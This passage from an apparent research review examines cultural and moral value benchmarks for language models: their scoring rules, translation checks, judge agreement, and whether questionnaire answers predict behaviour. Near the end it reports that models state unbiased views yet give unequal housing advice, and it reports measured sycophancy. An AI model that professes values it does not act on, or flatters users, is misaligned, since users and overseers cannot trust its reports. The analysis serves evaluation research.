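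Supryadi and colleagues worked in Indonesian throughout, from the news reports to the prompts for the tested models. KorNAT's questions also came from Korean news. Muthugala and colleagues wrote their benchmark in Sinhala and translated it into English, but they made their training set by translating English examples into Sinhala with Google Translate.

C-Voice has Chinese and English versions of the same stories, and models responded to them differently. The models supported patriotism more in Chinese than in English, and prosperity and dedication less. The difference could come from the models or from the translation.

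The choice of language also affects whom a benchmark represents. Tamil speakers could take part in the Sri Lankan survey, but the benchmark has no Tamil version. Muthugala and colleagues say this is because of the work a good version would take, and they plan to add one. The prompt that tells a model to answer as a Sri Lankan also specifies "Sinhalese Buddhist customs", which excludes the country's Hindus, Muslims and Christians. The work of adding Tamil doesn't explain this wording, which they could have fixed by deleting "Sinhalese Buddhist".

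### What counts as the right answer

C-Voice gives a model a percentage score for each value, based on how strongly the model supports the choice that upholds that value. It doesn't compare the model's choices with those Chinese people would make. A model that put patriotism first in every story, whatever the consequences, would get the highest possible score for patriotism, though few people would answer that way.

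The answer key for LKValues is based partly on the answers to school exam questions. The exams therefore help define what the benchmark treats as Sri Lankan values, even though the list of values came from a survey. Some of the results are odd. For example, one item labelled "Patriotism" is about the best way to teach pupils what their school does for the nation. In the key, teaching the subject matter is a better answer than singing the school anthem, but a patriotic Sri Lankan could reasonably disagree.

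Other items are so easy that they test little that is specific to Sri Lanka. In one, the question is how to deal peacefully with a colleague who spreads false rumours, and the wrong answer is to spread a false rumour about him. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 95 percent of the benchmark right. Muthugala and colleagues reply that they never claimed these values were unique to Sri Lanka and wanted to test whether models can apply common values in Sri Lankan settings. That aim is reasonable, but it means a high score is evidence of good general judgement and competence in Sinhala more than of closeness to Sri Lankan priorities.

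Lee and colleagues propose three ways to score a model's answers against the survey. Suppose 35 percent of Koreans disagree or strongly disagree with a statement, 20 percent are neutral, 30 percent agree and 15 percent strongly agree, and a model answers "agree". Under the simplest rule, the model's score is the share of people who gave the same answer, 0.30. The second rule combines "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", so the model scores 0.45. The third treats "neutral" as the only right answer whenever neither side has more than half of the responses, so "agree" would score 0 here and "neutral" would score 1.

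The choice of rule changed which model looked most Korean.

| | Exact answer | Merged answers | Neutral if opinion is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| Always answering "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Naver, South Korea) | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 |

PaLM-2 came first of seven models under the first two rules but did worse under the third than a model that always answers "neutral". HyperCLOVA X came first under the third, apparently because it avoids taking sides. Lee and colleagues also showed Koreans pairs of answers with reasons, one from PaLM-2 and one from Llama 2, which scored lowest under the merged rule. On 94 of 100 questions, most people preferred PaLM-2's answer. This supports the merged rule, at least for telling a strong model from a weak one, but it doesn't help decide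 whether a model should state an opinion or stay neutral.

Supryadi and colleagues score a model's choice on each dilemma by the share of respondents who made the same choice, with only five respondents per dilemma. If three of them choose option A, a model that chooses A scores 0.6. Even a model that always made the most popular choice would average only 0.616, because the respondents often disagreed. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.515, a level that Supryadi and colleagues describe as substantial misalignment. However, their agreement statistics imply that two respondents chose the same option only about 40 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 therefore matched an Indonesian respondent's choice more often than another respondent did.

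Supryadi and colleagues also count how often a model makes the most popular choice, which GPT-5.4 did 73 percent of the time. With five respondents per dilemma and four options, the most popular choice may have only two votes, and replacing one respondent could change it. The researchers acknowledge that the small number of answers per dilemma is a key limitation. They point out that their 185 respondents came from eight regions and 17 ethnic groups, but this variety can't make five answers a good estimate of national opinion on any one dilemma.

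Both teams score against the full spread of people's answers so that minority views count. A minority answer earns partial credit, but a model scores highest by always giving the majority answer. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one option and 40 percent the other on every question. A model that always picks the majority option scores 0.6. A model that gives each answer as often as people do scores $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, although it represents the population better.

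## How these benchmarks are validated across languages and social contexts

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its list of values is sensible and its scoring rule is clear. Its builders can check whether models answer consistently, whether translated questions keep their meaning, whether local judges agree about the questions, and whether people's answers fit what they say about their own values. The hardest check is whether a score means the same thing in different groups. Many researchers don't even report how consistent the answers are. Didenko and colleagues reviewed 14 tests of models' values or cultural leanings and found a statistic on repeatability for only three.

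### Stable answers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how consistently language models answer the ten survey questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 versions of the instructions. Every version asked the model to answer as a person, but the versions differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in wording, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". To measure chance variation, they also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds.

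For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 versions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the signal.

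Refusals ruled out three of the 120 combinations of model and question. Of the other 117, 49 had a ratio above 1 and 14 had a ratio above 2, and the worst ratio was 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, and the open model Qwen2.5-3B on none. The question about abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38.

A change in tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. With neutral instructions, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expression half. These results support the broad finding that models lean towards self-expression values, but not a claim that a particular model is closer to Sweden than to Denmark.

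The count of 49 depends partly on the formula. Suppose the seed noise is 0.3, the wording noise 0.9 and the spread between models 1.0. Adding the two kinds of noise gives a ratio of 1.2, so the question fails. But if the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is the root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.9^2}}{1.0}\approx 0.95$$

The question now passes. Nguyen and Ahmad mention this alternative but choose addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise. Addition makes a pass more convincing but failures more common. It can overstate the combined noise by at most a factor of 1.41, so the 14 combinations with ratios above 2 would fail under either method, while some of the other 35 might pass. For GPT-4o, the formula probably also counts some noise twice. The researchers asked it each version of a question once, at its default temperature, so the differences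 between versions already include random variation.

The label "culture" is also misleading, because the signal is the spread between models, not between human cultures. Suppose countries' averages on a ten-point question range from 2 to 9, and all the models average close to 8, with a spread of 0.3. A model with total noise of 0.5 would have a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.7 and fail, although its answers would clearly differ from those of most countries. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the spread and improve every other model's ratio. To find out whether a question can distinguish a model from a country's population, researchers would need to compare the noise with the spread between countries.

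A question can also have a good median ratio even when one model's answers are unstable. The question about homosexuality had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models nearly always gave the top score of 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one on 25 of the other 29 versions. Rewording a question to make it easier for models can make their answers less reliable. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, sometimes refused to say how important God was, so the researchers first asked about "the role of God". This made it the least reliable of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

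Nguyen and Ahmad say that their ratio tests reliability, not validity. That distinction matters for the benchmark that Didenko and colleagues built, which counts how often a model picks the more secular or more emancipative option. That option came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where a simple word-based check could identify it, and the main experiment never reversed the order. A stable score could therefore reflect a tendency to pick the second option. The team found no large order effects in a pilot, but it kept few details of how it ran the pilot.

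### Faithful translation

A common check on a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. Muthugala and colleagues did this for 500 examples from the Sinhala training set they built alongside their Sri Lankan benchmark. The average similarity was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and the examples needed only minor edits. This is reasonable evidence that the translator hadn't garbled the text, but translating back can undo some mistakes, so the comparison misses them.

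Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found a translation error in an Icelandic reading test. One question listed countries as possible answers, and the correct one was Turkey, but the Icelandic version gave *kalkúnn*, the bird. Checking the test by translating it back into English would miss this error, because *kalkúnn* becomes "turkey" again. The test's makers had said that fluent experts translated it without machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the Icelandic translators used machine translation anyway.

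Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, rated samples from 12 tests. None of the 250 items they sampled from a machine-translated test of everyday reasoning were valid. Fewer than a tenth of the items they sampled from a machine-translated version of MMLU were valid, though they sampled only 28. By contrast, they found no severely flawed items among 109 from a test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland.

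Tests that language models wrote and nobody checked also had problems. In one such test, fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. One item paired an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, who doesn't appear in the article. A test that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected was much better but still had some errors.

In tests of ability, researchers may notice a bad translation because strong models get the question wrong. Many value benchmarks have no right answers, so a bad translation is harder to spot. If the Sinhala version of a dilemma made one option sound ruder than it does in English, models might avoid that option in Sinhala, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in values.

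An accurately translated benchmark can still cover the wrong topics for speakers of the new language. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) cite research finding that 84.9 percent of the geography questions in a multilingual version of MMLU concerned North America or Europe. Translating those questions into Sinhala wouldn't make them more relevant to Sri Lanka.

### Agreement among local judges

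Muthugala and colleagues asked three Sri Lankans to label 100 news items with one of their 40 values. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judges agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The score was 0.81 out of 1. The same three people then judged 100 scenarios that a language model made from the news. Their agreement was 0.82 on whether a scenario fitted its value and 0.75 on whether the explanation was adequate.

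These scores are high, but like the back-translation result, they apply to the training set, not the benchmark. The same group also verified the benchmark's English translation. These checks don't test whether most Sri Lankans would choose the answers in the benchmark's key. Three judges can agree that a question is about patriotism and still disagree about the best answer.

A low kappa can be just as hard to interpret. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned ten World Values Survey questions into workplace, family and legal dilemmas for an experiment on changing models' activations. A woman from India, a man from Vietnam and Claude Opus 4.7 each checked 300 of the dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism. By majority vote, 98.7 percent passed, but kappa was close to zero.

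The judges passed nearly every dilemma. The two human judges agreed on 87.3 percent of them, but people who approve items that often would agree on about 88 percent by chance. Dang and colleagues therefore rely on the pass rate. That rate shows that the judges found few faults, but not that they would have noticed more serious ones. Claude flagged 25 dilemmas as not neutral, one human judge flagged 15, and the other flagged none.

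One remedy is to include some answers that labellers should reject. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, which introduces X-Value, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an answer to a question on a public issue expresses appropriate values. Two native speakers labelled the answers in each language, and a third settled their disagreements. For each language and topic, the set included ten answers that three language models had all judged inappropriate, and the team accepted the labelling only if speakers rejected more than 95 percent of these.

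This check catches careless judges, but it also rewards agreement with the models. If at least four of five models later flagged an answer that people had accepted, the team sent it back for review. The team did not recheck rejected answers in the same way, so the final labels may be stricter than the native speakers' own views.

### Agreement with people's own answers

Religious people actually choosing differently in a dilemma is better evidence that it tests religious values than judges saying it looks like such a test. To check this, Dang and colleagues had 65 people in Vietnam answer the ten original survey questions and 30 dilemmas, three for each question. They then used a correlation and a separate regression to test whether a person's survey answer predicted their choices. A positive correlation means that people chose as their survey answers would suggest.

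| Survey question | Correlation with choices | Significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | Yes |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | Yes |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | Yes, in both tests |
| Children's autonomy | 0.41 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.20 | No |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | No |
| National pride | 0.12 | No |
| Abortion | 0.07 | In the regression only |
| Security or self-expression as a national goal | −0.11 | No |
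| Trust in people | −0.30 | Yes, but in the wrong direction |

Dang and colleagues count six of the ten questions as supported because each had a significant result in at least one test. Trust shouldn't be among the six, since people who said that others can be trusted tended to choose the more cautious options. The evidence for abortion is mixed, which leaves four questions with clear support.

The researchers suggest that some dilemmas measure a broader idea than the survey question does. For instance, the dilemmas about national pride set nationalism against cosmopolitanism, but a person can be both proud of Vietnam and cosmopolitan. A larger sample might also reveal weaker links, since 65 people are too few to rule them out. Because all the respondents were Vietnamese, the results don't show that the dilemmas would work in Denmark, India or Mexico, the other three countries in the experiment.

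### Equal meaning across groups

Even a question that predicts people's choices in two countries may not allow a fair comparison between them. For that, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying value give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. A standard way to write this is

$$x = \tau + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a person's answer, $\xi$ is how strongly they hold the value, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and $\tau$ is the answer's starting point. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) distinguishes strong invariance, where the groups share these parameters, from metric invariance, where only $\lambda$ has to be the same.

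A survey might measure how much people want a say in decisions by asking how willing they are, from 0 to 10, to sign a petition. Signing is routine in country A but can get someone fired in country B. If people in both countries want a say equally, with $\xi = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, but $\tau$ is 2 in A and 0 in B, the average answers are 6 and 4. This difference comes entirely from the risk of signing, so it doesn't show that people in B care less about having a say. Within B, a higher score still indicates a stronger wish for a say. But if signing were so dangerous that almost nobody would do it, $\lambda$ might fall to 0.1, and we would learn very little about anyone's values from the answers.

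Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance in human surveys. Didenko and colleagues cite Sokolov's finding that only the pro-choice questions in Welzel's index of emancipative values were comparable across countries. Welzel argues that the problem is overstated, while Meuleman and others reply that ignoring it distorts the results. Many value benchmarks use these surveys as their reference profile, so if the survey scores of two countries aren't comparable, a model's distances from them aren't either.

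The evidence for comparing models with people is weaker. Many questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I act on impulse" alongside "I plan carefully". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues tested 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). They report that the correlation between scores on the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Models that agreed more with a statement tended to agree more with its opposite. If a questionnaire has no reversed items, this tendency can look like a consistent personality.

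Models also use the scale differently from people. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), 27 percent of people's answers were at the extremes, compared with 2.4 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's. The two papers explain models' answers to reversed items differently. *Probable but Not Valid* favours the explanation that models misread reversed or negated statements, but the study of 56 models found much the same pattern after removing reversed items that contained a negation. Either way, a 4 from a model may not mean the same as a 4 from a person.

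### Language and country

When a model answers differently in Hindi and English, it may have inferred that the user is Indian, or it may simply be less competent in Hindi. A researcher can separate the effect of language from that of country by asking the same question in both languages, with and without stating where the user lives. In Jeripity Venkata's study of advice, the English answers became much less individualist when users said they were from India.

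The C-Voice benchmark varies only the language of its stories. Hu and colleagues found that switching between English and Chinese affected Mistral and InternLM3 the most. Mistral was trained mainly on English text, while InternLM3 is strong in Chinese, so the size of the shift doesn't simply depend on which language a model handles better. Because C-Voice doesn't vary the country, it can't show whether the models were responding to the language itself or to an inference about the user.

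In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions asking for advice on topics such as health and business, without cultural details. They asked five models these questions in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, then translated the answers into English. Another model assigned each answer to one of six cultures, such as Indian or Latin American. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question.

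This is good evidence that language changes the background a model assumes. It is weaker evidence about values, since an answer can mention Indian banks without putting family before independence. The judge also had to choose one of the six cultures, even when an answer fitted none of them.

The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse. To check that the judge wasn't biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some answers in each direction. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. In another test, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on factual questions about different regions varied with the language, but it didn't vary significantly with which random string of characters was added to the questions. A benchmark that compares values across languages can therefore also pick up differences in competence.

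Gaps between languages are hard to interpret, because a low score in one language may not mean that a model understands its speakers' values poorly. X-Value has 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. When GPT-5.2 was given only a definition of appropriate values, it judged 83.1 percent of the Spanish answers correctly but only 56.7 percent of the Chinese ones. When Chen and colleagues gave it a detailed checklist, Chinese became its best language, at 79.1 percent, and Spanish fell to 68.3 percent.

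The checklist made GPT-5.2 much stricter. It then caught 95 percent of the inappropriate answers but accepted only 37 percent of the appropriate ones, so it would score best in languages with many inappropriate answers. The items also differ between languages because the researchers collected many from local websites, so gaps between languages could reflect the material as much as how well the model understands each culture. X-Value tests how well a model judges other answers, not which values its own advice favours.

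Using the same items in every language removes one of these problems. In an earlier study of six models and five languages, Didenko and colleagues found that a single model's answers often differed more between two languages than two models' answers differed within one language. Comparisons between models are more consistent across languages. When 11 models answered a Russian translation of the team's newer benchmark, their ranking agreed with their English ranking more than chance would explain.

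### Differences within countries

Speakers of one language, or citizens of one country, can also disagree. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They chose this survey partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than the World Values Survey. Earlier research also found that its questions on Schwartz's values were more comparable across countries.

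For each question, they scored how close a model's most common answer was to a respondent's:

$$A = 1-\frac{|a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of possible answers. They then averaged over the questions that every model had answered.

The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09. If every question had five options, this gap would be a little under half a step per question. The gap between Protestants and the religious groups furthest from the models, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, was 0.05. Models were also closer to people with more education, higher incomes and more interest in politics. Some of these gaps may come from questions about gender equality and gay rights, where most models either answered in favor of equal rights or refused to answer.

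Differences in wealth or education explained little of the gaps between countries. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had similar mixes of people.

The formula favours models that avoid taking sides. On a five-point question, a model that answers 3 scores at least 0.6 with every respondent, while a model that answers 5 scores only 0.2 with someone who answers 1. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint, and they had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups looked closer to the models only because they gave more moderate answers, and found that this didn't explain their main results. But the formula's bias toward midpoint answers still makes the ranking of the models hard to trust.

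How well nationality works for grouping people depends on the questions. Over the full set, a respondent's country explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in how close their answers were to a model's. Fifteen personal characteristics, including age, religion, income and education, together explained about as much or less. On the 21 questions about Schwartz's values, however, country explained much less than those characteristics for most models. A national average may be a reasonable reference profile for opinions on climate policy or the European Union, but it is a poor one for basic values.

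These results also matter for choosing who checks a benchmark. If the models' views are closer to those of educated people in Sri Lanka, as they are in Europe, the students who checked LKValues may be less likely than other Sri Lankans to notice when a question or its expected answer reflects a model's views.

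## Whether a model's stated values predict its behaviour

Psychologists usually ask people how important honesty is to them in order to predict how they will act. Researchers who give a language model the same questionnaire also assume that its answers predict its behaviour. If they are right, a model that rates honesty above loyalty should be more likely to tell the user to report her friend's invented dinners. Otherwise, the rating shows only how the model answers questionnaires, even if the rating is stable and the questionnaire is well translated.

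People's stated values only partly predict their behaviour, a mismatch psychologists call the value-action gap. Someone who cares about the environment may still put bottles in the ordinary rubbish because the recycling bin is three streets away. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that put the correlation between intending to do a specific thing and doing it at about 0.47. The correlation between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceeds 0.20, and at 0.20 a trait explains only about 4 percent of the differences in what people do.

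A weak link between stated values and behaviour would not be unique to models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models and 55 people a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. Values measured by the questionnaire and by the scenarios correlated at 0.4 in people and 0.3 in models.

The gap between stated values and behaviour probably has different causes in people and in models. People fall short of their values because acting on them takes effort or money, or because they are afraid. None of this applies to a model writing a reference letter. If its letters conflict with its questionnaire answers, a more likely explanation is that training shaped the two separately.

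### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established questionnaires. One measures sexism, with items such as "Women are too easily offended". Another measures a form of racism in which people blame Black people's disadvantages on a lack of effort. The third measures how much weight someone gives to five moral foundations: care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity.

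They first tested reliability by changing the prompts and counting how many answers stayed the same. Averaging their published scores over the 17 models gives these shares:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different punctuation at the end of the prompt | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reworded items | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

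People also change some answers when items are reworded, so the team gave both versions to 144 Americans as a baseline. Against that baseline, it judged the models' consistency acceptable. The models' inconsistency when the options were reversed is harder to excuse. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers about sexism, and Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism.

The models' scores on different questionnaires correlated in the same ways as people's scores do, which, taken alone, could reasonably suggest that the tests work. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models that gave more weight to authority tended to agree more that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that gave more weight to fairness tended to be less hostile to women (−0.37).

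Jung and colleagues then compared the questionnaire scores with behaviour in three tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on 227 moral dilemmas. The team excluded one model that didn't follow the instructions. For the other 16, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. On sexism and racism they were negative, and some were strong, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave worse.

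In the housing test, each user gave their race and a city, and the model picked five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Each neighbourhood's rating was the sum of seven standardised measures, such as income, rent and unemployment. All 16 models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users on average. The gap tended to grow with model size, although larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap rose from 0.86 for the 7B model to 3.21 for the 72B model.

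Model size may explain the negative correlation. A model can't steer anyone away from the wealthy parts of Chicago until it has learned which parts those are, and Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a gap of only 0.01. Larger models have probably also learned better which answers to a racism questionnaire are acceptable. The housing task may also measure something different from the questionnaire, since a model's advice could reflect an assumption that Black users want Black neighbours, which doesn't require blaming anyone for being poor. Whatever the explanation, someone who chose a model for its low racism score could easily end up with the one that gives the most unequal housing advice.

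The evidence on sexism is weaker because of how the researchers scored the letters. They counted words from five categories, three that earlier research associates with letters for men (such as "outstanding") and two that it associates with letters for women (such as "kind"). For a category associated with women, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{w_f/(t_f-w_f)}{w_m/(t_m-w_m)}$$

where $w_f$ is the number of words from the category in letters for women and $t_f$ is the total number of words in those letters. $w_m$ and $t_m$ are the same counts for men. For the other three categories they turned the ratio upside down. The sexism score is the average of the five ratios, and a score above 1 indicates stereotyped language.

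However, the published word list for one of the women's categories includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" adds to the count and "his work" does not. Suppose two 300-word letters, one about a woman and one about a man, differ only in their pronouns, and each has ten possessives and six other words from this category. The woman's letter has a count of 16 and the man's has 6. The odds ratio is then 2.76 and the sexism score is 1.35, although the letters treat the candidates identically. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so much of the measured sexism may come from "her" being both the object and the possessive form in English.

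The models' advice on the moral dilemmas differed too little for any questionnaire to predict much. Depending on the model, the advice supported authority in 23 to 34 percent of the relevant dilemmas, and for some models that share varied by 4 or 5 percentage points between runs.

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about women or Black people trigger responses learned in safety training, while requests for help writing a letter or finding a flat do not. This would explain how a model can express unbiased opinions and still give unequal advice. It would also mean that questionnaires are least informative about the prejudices that developers have worked hardest to remove from direct answers.

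### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Prejudice might be a special case, since developers train models specifically to avoid expressing it. Song and colleagues tested ordinary values and personality traits in eight open models. They compared the models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to 520 prewritten replies to everyday requests. For each model, they ranked Schwartz's ten values and five personality traits by each method and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

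| Comparison | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. On values, agreement between the long questionnaire and the replies varied a lot between models, from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. Some of that variation is probably chance, since there were only ten values to rank, but the questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the replies too consistently across the eight models for chance to explain.

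A model's answers to a questionnaire also look more consistent than its replies. On the long values questionnaire, labels for the value each item measured explained 53 percent of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23 percent when the researchers assigned the labels at random. For the replies, the labels explained about 4 percent, no more than random labels did. A stable disposition should affect the replies as well as the answers, although researchers often treat consistent answers as a sign of one.

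Song and colleagues propose that questionnaire items reveal what they test. An item about having "a forgiving nature" practically names the trait, so a model can recognise it and answer all similar items in the same agreeable way. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, accuracy averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 on the everyday replies. Part of that difference may be due to the modest cut-off of 0.3 for linking a reply to a value, since a model that sees no particular value in such a reply may not be far wrong.

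A rewriting experiment gives more direct evidence that recognisable items create the appearance of consistency. The researchers reworded all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make it less obvious what each one measured. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the labels explained fell from 49 to 24 percent, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell only from 53 to 43 percent, with a drop in only five models, a result that chance could produce. The rewording also disguised the values less successfully, since models' accuracy at recognising them dropped only from 0.70 to 0.63. The evidence is therefore strong for personality but only suggestive for values.

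Post-training may strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and aligned models, the labels on the original values items explained 42 percent of the variation before post-training and 61 percent after. With the disguised items, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. All four pairs showed the same pattern, but four pairs are too few for a statistically significant result.

Role-play widened the gap further. When prompted to answer as an elderly or left-wing person, models mostly shifted their questionnaire answers in the direction that surveys of such people would predict. The probabilities of their replies also shifted, but with no consistent relation to the survey results. A developer who checks a persona with a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that the persona will change the advice users get in the same way.

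To check whether the replies and questionnaires simply measure different things, the researchers used data from the people who had rated the replies. They estimated the links between replies and values from four-fifths of these people, then tested them on the rest. Those people identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so the two methods measure something in common in humans. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The people rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, which is another statement about themselves, whereas the models were tested on how likely they were to write it. People's questionnaire answers might predict the advice they would actually write less well than they predict these ratings.

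The probabilities also aren't a direct measure of how a model behaves when it writes its own replies. A model that would normally ask the user a question, or suggest a compromise that none of the five replies mentions, is scored on replies it would rarely give. Song and colleagues describe their measure as lying between questionnaires and free writing. Their results are good evidence that questionnaires don't predict this intermediate measure well, and somewhat weaker evidence about how well questionnaires predict what the models would write freely.

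### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values, a language model wrote one action that upholds the value and one that rejects it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models then rated how far they agreed with each value in each setting and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

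The researchers measured agreement between the tasks with an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2n_{\text{both}}}{2n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number of cases in which a model rejected the value in both tasks, and $n_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the number in which it rejected the value in only one. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest, 0.18. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

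These scores overstate the gap because the formula ignores every case in which a model endorsed the value both times, and models endorsed most values. The raw mismatch rate, 14 to 19 percent of cases, understates it, since a model that always endorsed everything would have no mismatches. After a rough correction for chance, based on the published figures, agreement is about 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.1 for GPT-3.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 chose the action that upheld the value almost every time, even for values it had said it rejected.

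Some mismatches also seem reasonable. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Ordinary managers do all of this, and a person can approve of it while disliking dominance over others. In another case, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly when it disagreed with them. The alternative was to support them always, which many loyal people would refuse to do. A mismatch may therefore show only that the action was a poor example of the value.

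Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice between two actions oversimplifies real decisions. The model also only selects descriptions of actions, so the study compares two kinds of statement.

### More specific questions

The questionnaires may be too general to predict behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about specific behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a risky card game, and then had them play it. They repeated this about 54 times per model with different random seeds, temperatures and instructions. Their correlations therefore measure whether a model acted more cautiously in the runs where it had stated a more cautious intention, whereas Jung and colleagues compared different models.

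| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three behaviours, the researchers report a pooled correlation of 0.40 within one conversation, close to the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour. Models' answers to questions about broad personality traits barely predicted their behaviour. In the last row, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations, similar to the housing results.

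Within one conversation, however, a model's answer is part of its input when it acts, so its behaviour may match the answer only because it is continuing that text. The second column matters more in practice, because a user who asks for advice doesn't first give the model a questionnaire. In that column, the link for sycophancy disappeared. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive link.

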